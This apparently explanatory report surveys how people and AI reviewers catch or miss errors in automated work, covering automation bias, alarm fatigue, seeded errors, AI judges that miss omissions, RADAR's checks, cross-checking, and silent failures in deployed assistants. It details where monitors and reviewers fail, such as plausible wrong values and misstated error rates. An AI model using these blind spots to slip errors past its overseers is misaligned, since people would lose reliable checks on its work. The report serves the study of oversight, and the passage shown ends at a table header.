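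| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group, though this extra time fell from about 12 seconds in the first half of the task to 8 in the second. Recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, so they were still reading the applications, but they didn't make the extra effort that the worse AI prompted.

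The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that took the recruiters' confidence into account. Recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher on it, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

Dell'Acqua doesn't report what share of the AI's errors the recruiters caught, but the figures in the table allow a rough estimate. By that estimate, recruiters with the better AI overruled about half of its wrong recommendations and 22% of its correct ones, while recruiters with the worse AI overruled about 95% of the wrong ones and 31% of the correct ones. On 100 applications, recruiters with the better AI would have missed about 7 errors and overruled 18 correct recommendations, compared with about 1 missed error and 23 overruled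 correct recommendations with the worse AI.

If this is right, a higher error rate did lead to fewer escaped errors, but false alarms cancelled out the gain. But the 95% is hard to believe, because these people got only 72% of decisions right without help. The follow rates and accuracies are regression estimates, and small inaccuracies in them could change the result considerably.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He notes that the two AIs also came with different descriptions. The better one had made "a few mistakes" and the worse one "some mistakes", so the wording may have influenced recruiters as much as the percentages did. He is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort would replicate.

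### Better automation usually helps

Collins also draws the opposite lesson from the same results, that people did more harm on this task by overruling good advice than by accepting bad advice. The better AI alone would have scored 85%, about ten points more than recruiters achieved with it, so the simplest improvement would have been to leave the recruiters out. Even when the AI was always right, and the recruiters had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, they followed it only 85% of the time.

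This won't be true of every task. The recruiters had little information about each applicant, while the analyst with the spending totals can check a figure against the payments. But it is a reason not to judge a method by its escape rate alone.

Research on other kinds of automation has mostly had similar results. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people are faster and more accurate with a highly reliable aid than with a less reliable one. In the paper's first experiment, students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses with an aid that was right 82% of the time, one that was right 50% of the time, or none. The 50% aid made them slower than no aid. Wickens and Dixon had earlier estimated that an aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below roughly 70% to 75%.

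Dell'Acqua's worse AI was at the top of that range and still helped slightly. The threshold may also be lower where answers are easy to check, since a wrong answer then does little harm. But a firm shouldn't expect a method's errors to help just because they keep reviewers alert.

Checking less can also be reasonable. If B's error rate fell to 0.5%, then under the model of checking described earlier, the reviewer should accept every total, and doing so wouldn't be complacent. Merritt and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to identify complacency. Some infer it only when someone has missed a failure, but that makes the definition depend on the result it is supposed to explain. Others compare how often people check with how often they should, which requires knowing the error rate and how much harm a missed error would do.

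### Alarms that people learn to ignore

People stop responding to a system's failure alarms when those alarms are usually false. The rarer real errors are, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

Suppose an automatic check flags 90% of wrong totals and 5% of correct ones. With method A, it raises 135 flags in 1,000 totals, of which 90 are real errors. With method B, it raises 84, of which 36 are real. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, it would raise about 54, of which only four or five would be real. The check is equally accurate in all three cases, but in the last one a reviewer learns that more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

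Loud failures therefore help only if most are genuine. In Necula's test with official statistics, nearly half of the rejections by the first version of the checks were false alarms. A reviewer who dealt with those rejections every day might well start approving them without looking. The firm could make the check less sensitive as the error rate falls, but the check would then miss more of the remaining errors.

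### When a filter removes only the visible errors

The rule that misses have to rise by more than a factor of f assumes that a better method makes fewer errors of every kind, but many improvements mainly remove errors that reviewers would have caught, as Necula's automatic retries did.

Suppose 70 of method A's 100 errors are crashes and obvious nonsense, and the other 30 look normal. Reviewers catch all 70 obvious errors and 20 of the others, so they miss 10. The firm then adds a filter that automatically repairs the 70 obvious errors. The error rate drops from 10% to 3%, but if reviewers work as carefully as before, they still catch 20 of the remaining 30 errors and miss 10.

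Here any loss of attention makes the result worse than it was without the filter. If reviewers relax and catch only 15 of the 30 errors, the other 15 escape. Using the earlier figures of 10 minutes per correction and 600 per escape, the filter saves 700 minutes of corrections, but the five additional escapes add about 3,000 minutes. Two additional escapes would be enough to cancel the saving.

Reviewers have some reason to relax, since ten totals in a hundred were wrong before the filter and three in a hundred are wrong now. They may also take the absence of an error message as evidence that the total is correct. It is some evidence, because the filter has ruled out crashes, but the filter doesn't detect a wrong unit or a missing month.

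None of the experiments above tested this situation directly, but aviation accidents show how a display that gives no sign of a problem can mislead people. Gouraud and colleagues describe a crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France in which the pilots selected the wrong units for their descent. The display didn't show the unit, and the aircraft descended far more steeply than they intended. They also cite an analysis of incident reports in which 77% of the cases of suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable lapse of vigilance. Because the analysis covers only incidents, that figure doesn't measure how often people who rely on automation become inattentive.

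A firm can reduce the risk by telling reviewers what the filter has and hasn't checked. The message "The program ran and the output has the right format" gives a reviewer less reason to relax than a green tick does.

### Seeded errors and other remedies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Awareness is a sensible start but probably not enough. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which people who adjusted their trust to an aid's changing reliability were no better at identifying its failures.

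The simulator experiment suggests giving reviewers time with no competing task. It also suggests varying the system's reliability, since people noticed more failures when reliability changed every ten minutes. A firm could do this by switching between a better and a worse model, but the worse model would make real errors, and reviewers would miss some of them.

Seeding known errors among the real outputs avoids this problem, and someone removes any that reviewers miss before they do harm. Airport scanners in many countries already do something similar. They add false images of guns or explosives to the images of passengers' bags and immediately notify screeners who spot one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

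Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether seeding makes people better at finding real targets. Students searched for a T among Ls, and in one block of trials the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T. Students then found more of the real Ts, without raising more false alarms.

In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the seeded displays contained one letter more often than the other. The more often a letter appeared in the seeded displays, the more students improved at detecting real instances of it. They didn't improve at detecting a letter that never appeared there. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested a reason for the improvement. Students looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the seeded displays, though they didn't inspect more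 items. Their detection rate across both letters rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

So planting wrong columns in the spending totals would probably help reviewers find wrong columns but not missing months. The firm would have to know which errors its method makes, including the silent ones, and plant those.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven earlier attempts to reduce the prevalence effect worked. That method inserted short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

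Becker and colleagues list other remedies that didn't solve the problem in experiments, such as making people wait before answering or using an eye tracker to show them which areas they hadn't looked at. The prevalence effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether there was one, but it came back when they then had to decide whether that item was a real target. A firm could ask reviewers to name the most doubtful figure in each report, but they would still have to decide whether to reject it.

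Some researchers have also given people false feedback, telling them they had missed targets when they hadn't. This makes people more willing to report a target, and in one mammography experiment exaggerated feedback made them too willing. The method also depends on deceiving reviewers, who may stop believing any feedback once they find out.

The firm could spare the time for seeding with method B. Adding 67 wrong totals to every 1,000 would raise the share of wrong ones from 4% to 10%, the same as with method A. Checking the added totals would take roughly 540 minutes, at about eight minutes each. If detection rose by 7.6 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking experiment, reviewers would catch three more of the 40 real errors and save about 1,800 minutes. The real gain could be smaller, because the students in that experiment saw one seeded display for every three real ones. But even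 if seeding didn't improve detection, the firm would learn what share of the planted errors its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from its ordinary records.

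## AI reviewers and automatic checks

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored when errors are rare, and it can check every output for much less than a person would cost. But if it runs on the same kind of model that produced the output, it may accept that model's plausible mistakes.

### Error messages and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether AI agents notice when something goes wrong in their own work. In 1,920 trials with six models, agents used software tools for tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, Kraishan made one tool fail once. Sometimes the agent got an error message because the tool had timed out, disappeared or stopped accepting one of its settings. In other trials, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing.

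| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Error message | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The three kinds of error message had nearly identical detection rates, although they called for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content a tool returns.

An AI reviewer with these rates would catch about 24 of the 40 errors in method B's totals. It would also wrongly flag about 257 of the 960 correct totals, so only about one flag in twelve would point to a real error.

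Three of the six models were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. They treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than comparable models without this step, though the difference was clear only for the Qwen models. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but recovered from faults about as often as the others.

Kraishan also told two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but their detection rate for wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. A short warning did help in an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, where the models only had to judge a single output. A separate reviewer with nothing else to do may therefore notice more errors than an agent in the middle of a task.

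Kraishan's models date from 2025 or earlier. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on online shopping tasks. Each model continued from the same record of earlier steps, in which one value was correct, wrong but plausible, or replaced by an explicit failure.

| Range across ten models | Correct value | Plausible wrong value | Explicit failure |
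|---|---|---|---|
| Agent noticed a problem | – | 21–34% | 47–59% |
| Agent completed the task | 72–83% | 28–40% | 51–56% |

These detection rates are lower than Kraishan's, partly because noticing a problem counted only if the agent also acted on it. The second row is direct evidence for preferring visible errors, because every model completed more tasks when the value was obviously missing than when it was wrong but looked right.

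The agents noticed 34% of wrong numbers but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. People in the emissions experiment similarly caught most garbled figures but few that violated a definition.

Many agents that noticed an error didn't call the tool again, although doing so would have returned the correct value. Those that did completed 65.5% of their tasks, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed an error but didn't call it again. When Zhang and colleagues required three of the models to consider whether each result was trustworthy, the models noticed more errors but completed few additional tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before. A firm might do better to have software fetch the value again whenever the agent raises a doubt.

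### A reviewer that trusts the stated error rate

An AI reviewer may also choose to check too little. Lijo tested this with one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Some briefs had one planted error, such as swapped digits or a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

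When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always looked up every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it looked up every figure in just over half of them, and at 10% or more it did so in all of them. This is close to what the earlier analysis recommends for a search that can cover everything, although a single lookup already caught about a third of the errors.

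Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer did not look anything up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. When given the true rate, it always checked, and no errors got through. Based on the times assigned in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the errors the reviewer missed lost an average of 135 minutes.

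The reviewer could recognise the errors, and it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Not checking was the sensible response to the stated rate of 3%, which is below the 4.5% threshold. If the stated rate had been 10%, which is still far too low, the reviewer would probably have checked everything.

A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified did little good. In 26 of 40 reviews the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still contained an error. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection, but warning about it did not. A firm could also decide which figures the reviewer must look up, so that the reviewer's opinion of the drafter doesn't matter.

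Lijo tested only one reviewer, using planted errors and stated costs. An AI reviewer might behave differently if the costs weren't stated. But the experiment shows that underestimating the error rate is enough to make a reviewer complacent, even without boredom.

### What AI reviewers overlook

AI reviewers are particularly weak at catching omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. They copied accurate notes and introduced one error into each copy by removing, adding or changing a fact. AI judges then scored each note against the transcript of the consultation.

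The eight judge designs rated the faulty copy below the accurate note for 79% to 94% of the added or changed facts but only 50% to 63% of the omissions. Random scoring would do so half of the time. In practice a judge has only one version of a note, which makes the task harder. Two of the designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the accurate ones.

Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. They got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note.

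| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Accurate notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt also cost about a tenth as much per note, but both methods still missed most omissions. They did worst when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, for example by leaving out an examination finding but referring to it in the diagnosis.

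The judges in the main comparison had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers also tried two of the designs on a model from another family that reasoned before answering. One design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and 1% to 4% of the accurate ones, but it was still much better at detecting added or changed facts.

Omissions are probably hard for people as well as AI reviewers to catch. The 800 participants in Park and colleagues' experiment caught missing steps much less often than invented details. Fox and colleagues suggest that people don't have this weakness, because the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages in their experiment caught omissions about as often as false statements, but that experiment had only two errors of each kind.

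Litvak's test with psychology papers also supports this, since the seven planted errors that every AI system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that either was missing. Litvak didn't have people review the same papers, so the test can't show whether they would have noticed the omissions.

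AI reviewers also seem to miss concerns that depend on knowing what a project needs. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. They collected 1,912 valid concerns raised by human reviewers, then asked three AI reviewers to examine the same changes. The best AI reviewer raised 3.9% of those concerns and the worst 1.3%. Together, the three raised 6.9%.

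| Concern | Raised by people | Raised by the best AI reviewer for that concern |
|---|---|---|
| A command, path or link doesn't work | 134 | 9 |
| A statement about the project is wrong | 199 | 10 |
| Something is missing | 648 | 27 |
| The rule has no practical value | 146 | 1 |
| The file refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 |

These percentages probably make AI reviewers look worse than they are. The benchmark contains only concerns that people raised, so an AI reviewer gets no credit for a valid concern that people missed. Yang and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the concerns a second human reviewer would have raised, and two people may well object to different things in the same file. But the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed were more than matters of taste, since authors had acted on 71% of those with a known outcome.

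AI reviewers do much better on ordinary code than on instruction files. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which individual tools found 20% to 32% of the concerns and another in which the best tool found 73% to 77%. A reviewer can check code against tests and documentation, but the purpose of an instruction file may be known only to its maintainers. An AI reviewer would have the same problem with the spending totals if nobody had written down when the department's financial year starts.

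### How RADAR makes silent errors visible

An automatic check can be more reliable than a model's general impression if it compares each step with recorded facts. RADAR, the data-analysis system by Yan and colleagues, works in this way:

1. It records what each file contains, such as column names and typical values, and whether it read the whole file or only part of it.
2. When a question arrives, it selects the files that seem relevant and shows the agent extracts, along with where they came from.
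3. The agent requests each operation in a fixed form that names the input tables and the result.
4. Before running a query, RADAR compares it with what it has recorded about those tables. If the two conflict, it rejects the query and tells the agent why.
5. After running an operation, it records facts such as the number of rows, and warns the agent if the result looks suspicious.
6. The agent revises the operation and RADAR checks it again.

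For example, an agent might search for rows where the country is "United States" when the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". An ordinary program would run the query and find no rows, and the agent might report a total of zero. RADAR rejects the query and lists the actual values. It does this only if it has a complete list of the values in that column, because a value missing from a sample could still appear elsewhere in the column. This rule avoids many false alarms but lets some errors through.

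RADAR treats an empty result as a warning rather than an error and leaves the decision to the agent, since the correct answer may be that no rows match. In another task, combining two tables silently dropped one year of data. RADAR's record of the agent's inspection showed that the year was missing, and the agent repaired the analysis. A similar record could reveal that December's payments had disappeared during the calculation, but not that they were missing from the original file.

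RADAR made 289 silent errors over 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. When Yan and colleagues turned off RADAR's checks, feedback and repairs, the number rose to 377. When they kept these on but gave the agent only basic information about the files, the number was 409. Checking the steps was therefore not enough without good information to check them against.

The improvement depended on the kind of error. Among the results each system delivered, the share with mistakes in combining or transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while the share that used the wrong data or the wrong part of it fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. RADAR can detect that a query has no rule for matching the rows of two tables, but it can't detect that the user meant a different year.

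RADAR shows the conflicts to the agent, which often fixes them before a person sees the result. This reduces visible failures proportionally more than silent ones. Silent errors made up 83% of DS-STAR's failures (silent errors plus missing results) and 92% of RADAR's. A reviewer would see fewer bad results but have less reason to suspect the ones that remained. The firm could offset this by giving reviewers the list of rejected steps, so they can look more closely at analyses where the agent had trouble.

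### Checking against an independent source

RADAR compares an analysis with the files, so an error in the files themselves can pass every check. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that answers questions about companies. When asked how NVIDIA's revenue had changed, the system gave sample figures for a rival company, AMD. Its automatic check accepted the answer because every number matched the system's notes, and it didn't verify which company the notes were about.

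Rajpurohit and colleagues took 60 questions about real company filings and changed the key figure in each supporting passage by 18% or 27%. A small language model, Mistral-7B, answered from the altered passages, and the researchers compared two checks.

| An answer passes if its figure appears in | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| The altered passage that the model read | 35% | 65% |
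| The original passage | 77% | 23% |

If all the evidence is corrupted, the silent error rate is 0.65 when the check shares the model's evidence and 0.23 when it uses the independent source. A check against shared evidence can catch a figure that appears nowhere in the passage, but it accepts an altered figure that the model copied correctly. The independent check can also miss errors, because it accepts any figure that appears in the original passage, even one that doesn't answer the question.

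Asking the same model several times didn't help either. With the correct passage, an average of 55% of its five answers agreed, and half of the majority answers were right. With the altered passage, agreement was 59%, and none of the majority answers were right.

The difference was smaller for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model, over 40 questions, with 68% of errors caught using shared evidence and 90% using the original passage. Both models are small by current standards, so the exact rates may not apply to better ones. The result for the original passage is also an upper limit, because the researchers knew that the passage was correct. In ordinary work, a second source may be incomplete or contain errors.

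A second AI that reads the same payments table can't replace checking the spending totals against the bank statements. That check helps only if the table didn't come from those statements.

### Disagreement as a warning

A firm without an independent source can still have the AI do a task several times and look for differences. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) did this with simple Python problems. They had each of 16 models write ten programs for every problem and compared the programs' outputs on about 1,000 generated inputs.

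If a problem has one correct answer for each input, two programs that give different answers can't both be right. The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong. It follows that

disagreement rate ≤ 2 × error rate

If pairs of programs disagree on 6% of inputs, the average error rate must be at least 3%. In theory, the method never raises a false alarm about a model that always gets a problem right, but an ambiguous request can cause one by producing two different but reasonable programs. A disagreement also doesn't show which program to trust.

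On average, disagreement exposed about two thirds of the problems on which a model made errors. Adding programs exposed more of these problems, but with diminishing returns, as these results for GPT-4o on 426 problems show.

| Programs per problem | Faulty problems exposed | Cost of writing all the programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | $43.95 |

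A cheaper improvement was to make the programs more varied. Valentin and colleagues raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.2 to 1. Ten programs then exposed 81% of the faulty problems instead of 54%, at almost the same cost.

The method can't detect a mistake that all the programs share. On the same set of problems, the average error rate across all models was 30% overall and 19% where the programs showed no disagreement, so agreement was only weak evidence that they were right. The models date from 2023 to mid-2025 and the problems were simple, so these rates may be different for current work.

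Using different systems catches more errors than rerunning the same one. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, while pooling all the systems raised the number caught from 71 to 93. But different systems still miss some of the same errors. Together, the 11 systems missed seven in 100, whereas they would have missed fewer than one in 1,000 if each had missed errors independently.

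### Cross-checking methods A and B

The firm could run both methods on every task and have a person check the total only when the two results differ. If A's 100 errors and B's 40 never fall on the same task, the methods would disagree on 140 of 1,000 tasks, and every error would be visible. If a person needs 10 minutes to find each correct total, the checking would take an average of 1.4 minutes per task across all 1,000.

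Now suppose both methods give the same wrong total on 20 tasks, perhaps because they both use the wrong financial year. They would disagree on only 100 tasks, and the 20 wrong totals would pass. If each escaped error loses 600 minutes, the average rises to 13 minutes per task, more than twice the 6.1 minutes for method A with a well-informed human reviewer.

Cross-checking takes less of people's time than that reviewer if the methods give the same wrong total on no more than about eight tasks in 1,000. The firm can't see this number in its records, because a shared mistake looks like agreement. To estimate it, the firm has to check a sample of the matching totals against another source.

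Comparing a program's result with a direct answer is a better check than comparing two programs from the same model when the likely mistake is in the arithmetic or the code. If the request is ambiguous or the table is incomplete, the program and the direct answer may well be wrong in the same way. Separately written instructions for each method, or data from different systems, would make shared mistakes less likely.

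### The price of having both

RADAR shows that a system can make fewer errors, and fewer silent ones, without costing more to run. On one set of 104 tasks, it scored 0.723 out of 1, compared with 0.484 for DS-STAR. It cost $1.16 for the whole set and took 89 seconds per task, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR. But someone has to design and maintain the rules. RADAR also did worse than DS-STAR on the easy tasks of another test, with 80.6% correct compared with 86.1%.

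Other checks are not worthwhile when errors are already rare. Lijo compared a small model whose drafts went to the AI reviewer with a larger model working alone. The small model and reviewer together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as the larger model, and the reviewer had nothing to correct. None of the small model's 140 drafts in the experiment contained an error of its own, so its error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Since checking was worthwhile only above 4.5%, the firm could have skipped the review.

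False alarms add to the time spent on checking. An AI reviewer that, like Kraishan's, flagged 58.8% of wrong values and 26.8% of correct ones would still be worth using on method B if nobody else checked the totals. It would save about 14 minutes per task by catching errors that would otherwise escape, and people would spend about 2.6 minutes per task on false alarms. If B's error rate fell below about 0.8%, the false alarms would take more time than the reviewer saved. A more selective check, such as RADAR's rule about complete lists, would remain worthwhile at lower error rates.

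Most of the remaining errors are ones that no available record contradicts, such as a misunderstood request. The firm can make some of these detectable by writing down what it wants. For example, if the instructions state that the department's financial year runs from April to March, a simple program can reject a total that includes payments made outside those dates.

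## Silent failures in systems already in use

A firm's records of its AI systems cover things that experiments with planted errors leave out, such as the mistakes the systems make in daily use, how long those mistakes last and how people check when they have other work to do. The main weakness of such records is that an error seldom enters them unless someone notices it, so the firm, unlike researchers who plant errors, doesn't know how many there are to find.

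With the spending totals, for example, anyone who relied on the firm's records of caught errors would think method A errs nine times as often as method B, when it actually errs 2.5 times as often.

### Why records over-represent visible errors

Pandey and Singh argue that the same bias affects issue trackers, the public lists where developers report software faults. Silent failures may be rare in these lists only because few organisations can detect them.

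Their catalogue of gateway failures contains two silent ones, both found indirectly. In the first, a test system mixed up the histories of conversations that ran at the same time. It worked almost perfectly with five conversations at once, but with 100 its score for keeping conversations intact fell to about 28%. Every request still returned a success code, and Pandey and Singh noticed the problem only because they were scoring the content of the replies. In the second, a gateway gave several simultaneous requests the same number, and the receiving program joined their contents. A developer found this by reading the raw data while investigating an error that seemed unrelated.

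The catalogue probably has the same bias. Pandey and Singh searched issue trackers for phrases such as "connection timeout", which describe visible symptoms. They also left out general complaints that a model had got worse, because nobody could verify them. That rule is reasonable, but users of a silently failing system may only be able to offer a vague complaint. The catalogue shows how the bias arises but is too small to measure it.

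### Conversations in which nobody complained

Potts and Sudhof looked for failures in complete conversations, so they didn't have to wait for anyone to report them. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who used ChatGPT for free and agreed to have their conversations published. After removing immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests, they randomly sampled 100,000 conversations in English.

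AI models did the labelling in two steps. Three models first tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used only a summary of the tags, not the conversation, to label whether something had gone wrong and whether the user had reacted.

| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
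| Invisible: the user didn't react | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems only | 5,557 | 9% |

On a sample of 10,000 conversations, a second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with 94% of Claude's labels. Both models worked from the same tags, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right. When they read the conversations instead, they agreed on 86%. They also agreed only moderately about which replies contained a factual error.

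The larger problem is that the lack of a reaction doesn't show whether the user noticed the failure. The labelling instructions define an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or did not react to, so the label covers both users who missed the error and users who noticed it but said nothing. In the 63% of conversations where the user sent a single message, someone who saw that the answer was wrong and looked elsewhere would leave the same record as someone who believed it.

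In conversations with more than one message, 50% of failures were invisible. The drop from 79% to 50% implies that single-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, although Potts and Sudhof say they don't. In the most common pattern of invisible failure, the user stopped writing before getting what they wanted. Many of these users may have left because they could see that the answer was no use.

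The share of errors that users missed could therefore be much lower than 79%. It could also be higher, because the labelling models may themselves have missed some plausible wrong answers and counted those conversations as successes. The figure does show that a company that waits for users to complain or correct the chatbot would have learned of only about a fifth of the failing conversations, even counting the mixed ones.

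Visible failures were most over-represented in conversations about software development. This fits the idea that code exposes errors, but programmers may also be more willing than other users to tell a chatbot that it is wrong.

These chatbots are now old, and newer models failed less than 10% of the time on 2,000 of the single-message requests, down from 41.7%.

### Eight weeks of incidents in one system

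Wu could better tell when people noticed failures because he ran the personal assistant he was studying. It had about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest. He recorded 22 incidents between April and June 2026 in which something was going wrong while every automatic indicator showed no problem.

In the longest silent failure, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because the operating system denied the backup program access to the drive. The operating system also blocked some of the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded the empty output as normal. In another incident, which lasted 13 hours, the assistant wrote a note in a file that the system reserved for control messages, and from then on every reply the user received was empty.

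People discovered about 70% of the failures by looking at what the system had delivered. They noticed, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should, caught almost none of the failures. This is partly because Wu chose incidents that were silent failures, and a fault that a test caught would never have become one.

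Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and asked whether the system's 827 other automatic checks, as they stood before each incident, could have caught it. They could not have fully caught any of the 15, but could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. Automatic checks were thus much better at stopping known failures than at finding new ones. For months, 67 automatic checks had also been running empty code, so they always passed.

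The 70% figure is a share of only the silent failures that someone eventually found. If another 22 were still unnoticed when the study ended, people would have found only about 35% of the total by looking at the output. Some failures could also take longer than 60 days to discover. The system had been running for only about three months, so the record couldn't include a failure that takes a year to find.

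Wu expects these types of failure in other systems that run on a schedule and send their output to people, but he doesn't claim that the percentages will be the same. That seems right, since errors get lost between programs in any large system, and any language model can turn an error message into a fail-plausible report. The 70% depends much more on the operator, whom Wu describes as unusually attentive and whose routine included half an hour each week of just looking at the output. A firm whose staff skim hundreds of AI reports a day might find fewer failures this way, and find them later.

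### What developers check and what they skip

Software developers were among the first to supervise AI agents in their daily work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits on what an agent could do, agreed on a plan with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

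How closely developers reviewed the code depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes built only for demonstration. This is roughly the right approach under the model of checking, since an error in a prototype does little harm.

But developers also took shortcuts in reviews that mattered. They said there was a lot of code, and it was slow to read because they hadn't written it. After each fix by the agent, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed other parts. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts, each of which would let through a different kind of error in the spending totals.

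| Shortcut | Example of an error it could miss |
|---|---|
| Reading the agent's plan instead of its code | The plan names the right column, but the program uses another |
| Accepting code that passes its tests | No test includes a payment in a second currency |
| Skimming the code or the agent's summary | One date in a filter is wrong |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar material | The program breaks an accounting rule the reviewer doesn't know |

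Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were experienced users of agents, so the interviews can't show how common each shortcut is. *Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), does suggest that such checks often fail. In it, 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a defect.

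Participants did at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 tasks with such a defect, but only 35 tasks included a test that could reveal a relevant problem. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A log showing that someone ran a test or asked the agent to check its work would therefore be weak evidence that they could have found the error.

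Larger studies suggest that human review of code is becoming less thorough. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the main version. In a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI in open-source projects received no explicit review before they were closed.

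*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that showed signs of it. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had on all changes in early 2024. Reviewers may have read less carefully, or there may have been less to criticise.

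### Twice as many changes, no more reversals

These explanations are hard to tell apart in one company's records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

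Review didn't keep up. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the firm increasingly relied on AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier merged change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts miss many defects and incidents.

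People revert a change because of an error only if they notice the error, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. The share of changes they revert therefore depends on both how many errors there are and how many they find. In the following invented example, developers revert every change in which they find an error after merging.

| | Before AI | After AI, same quality | After AI, more silent errors |
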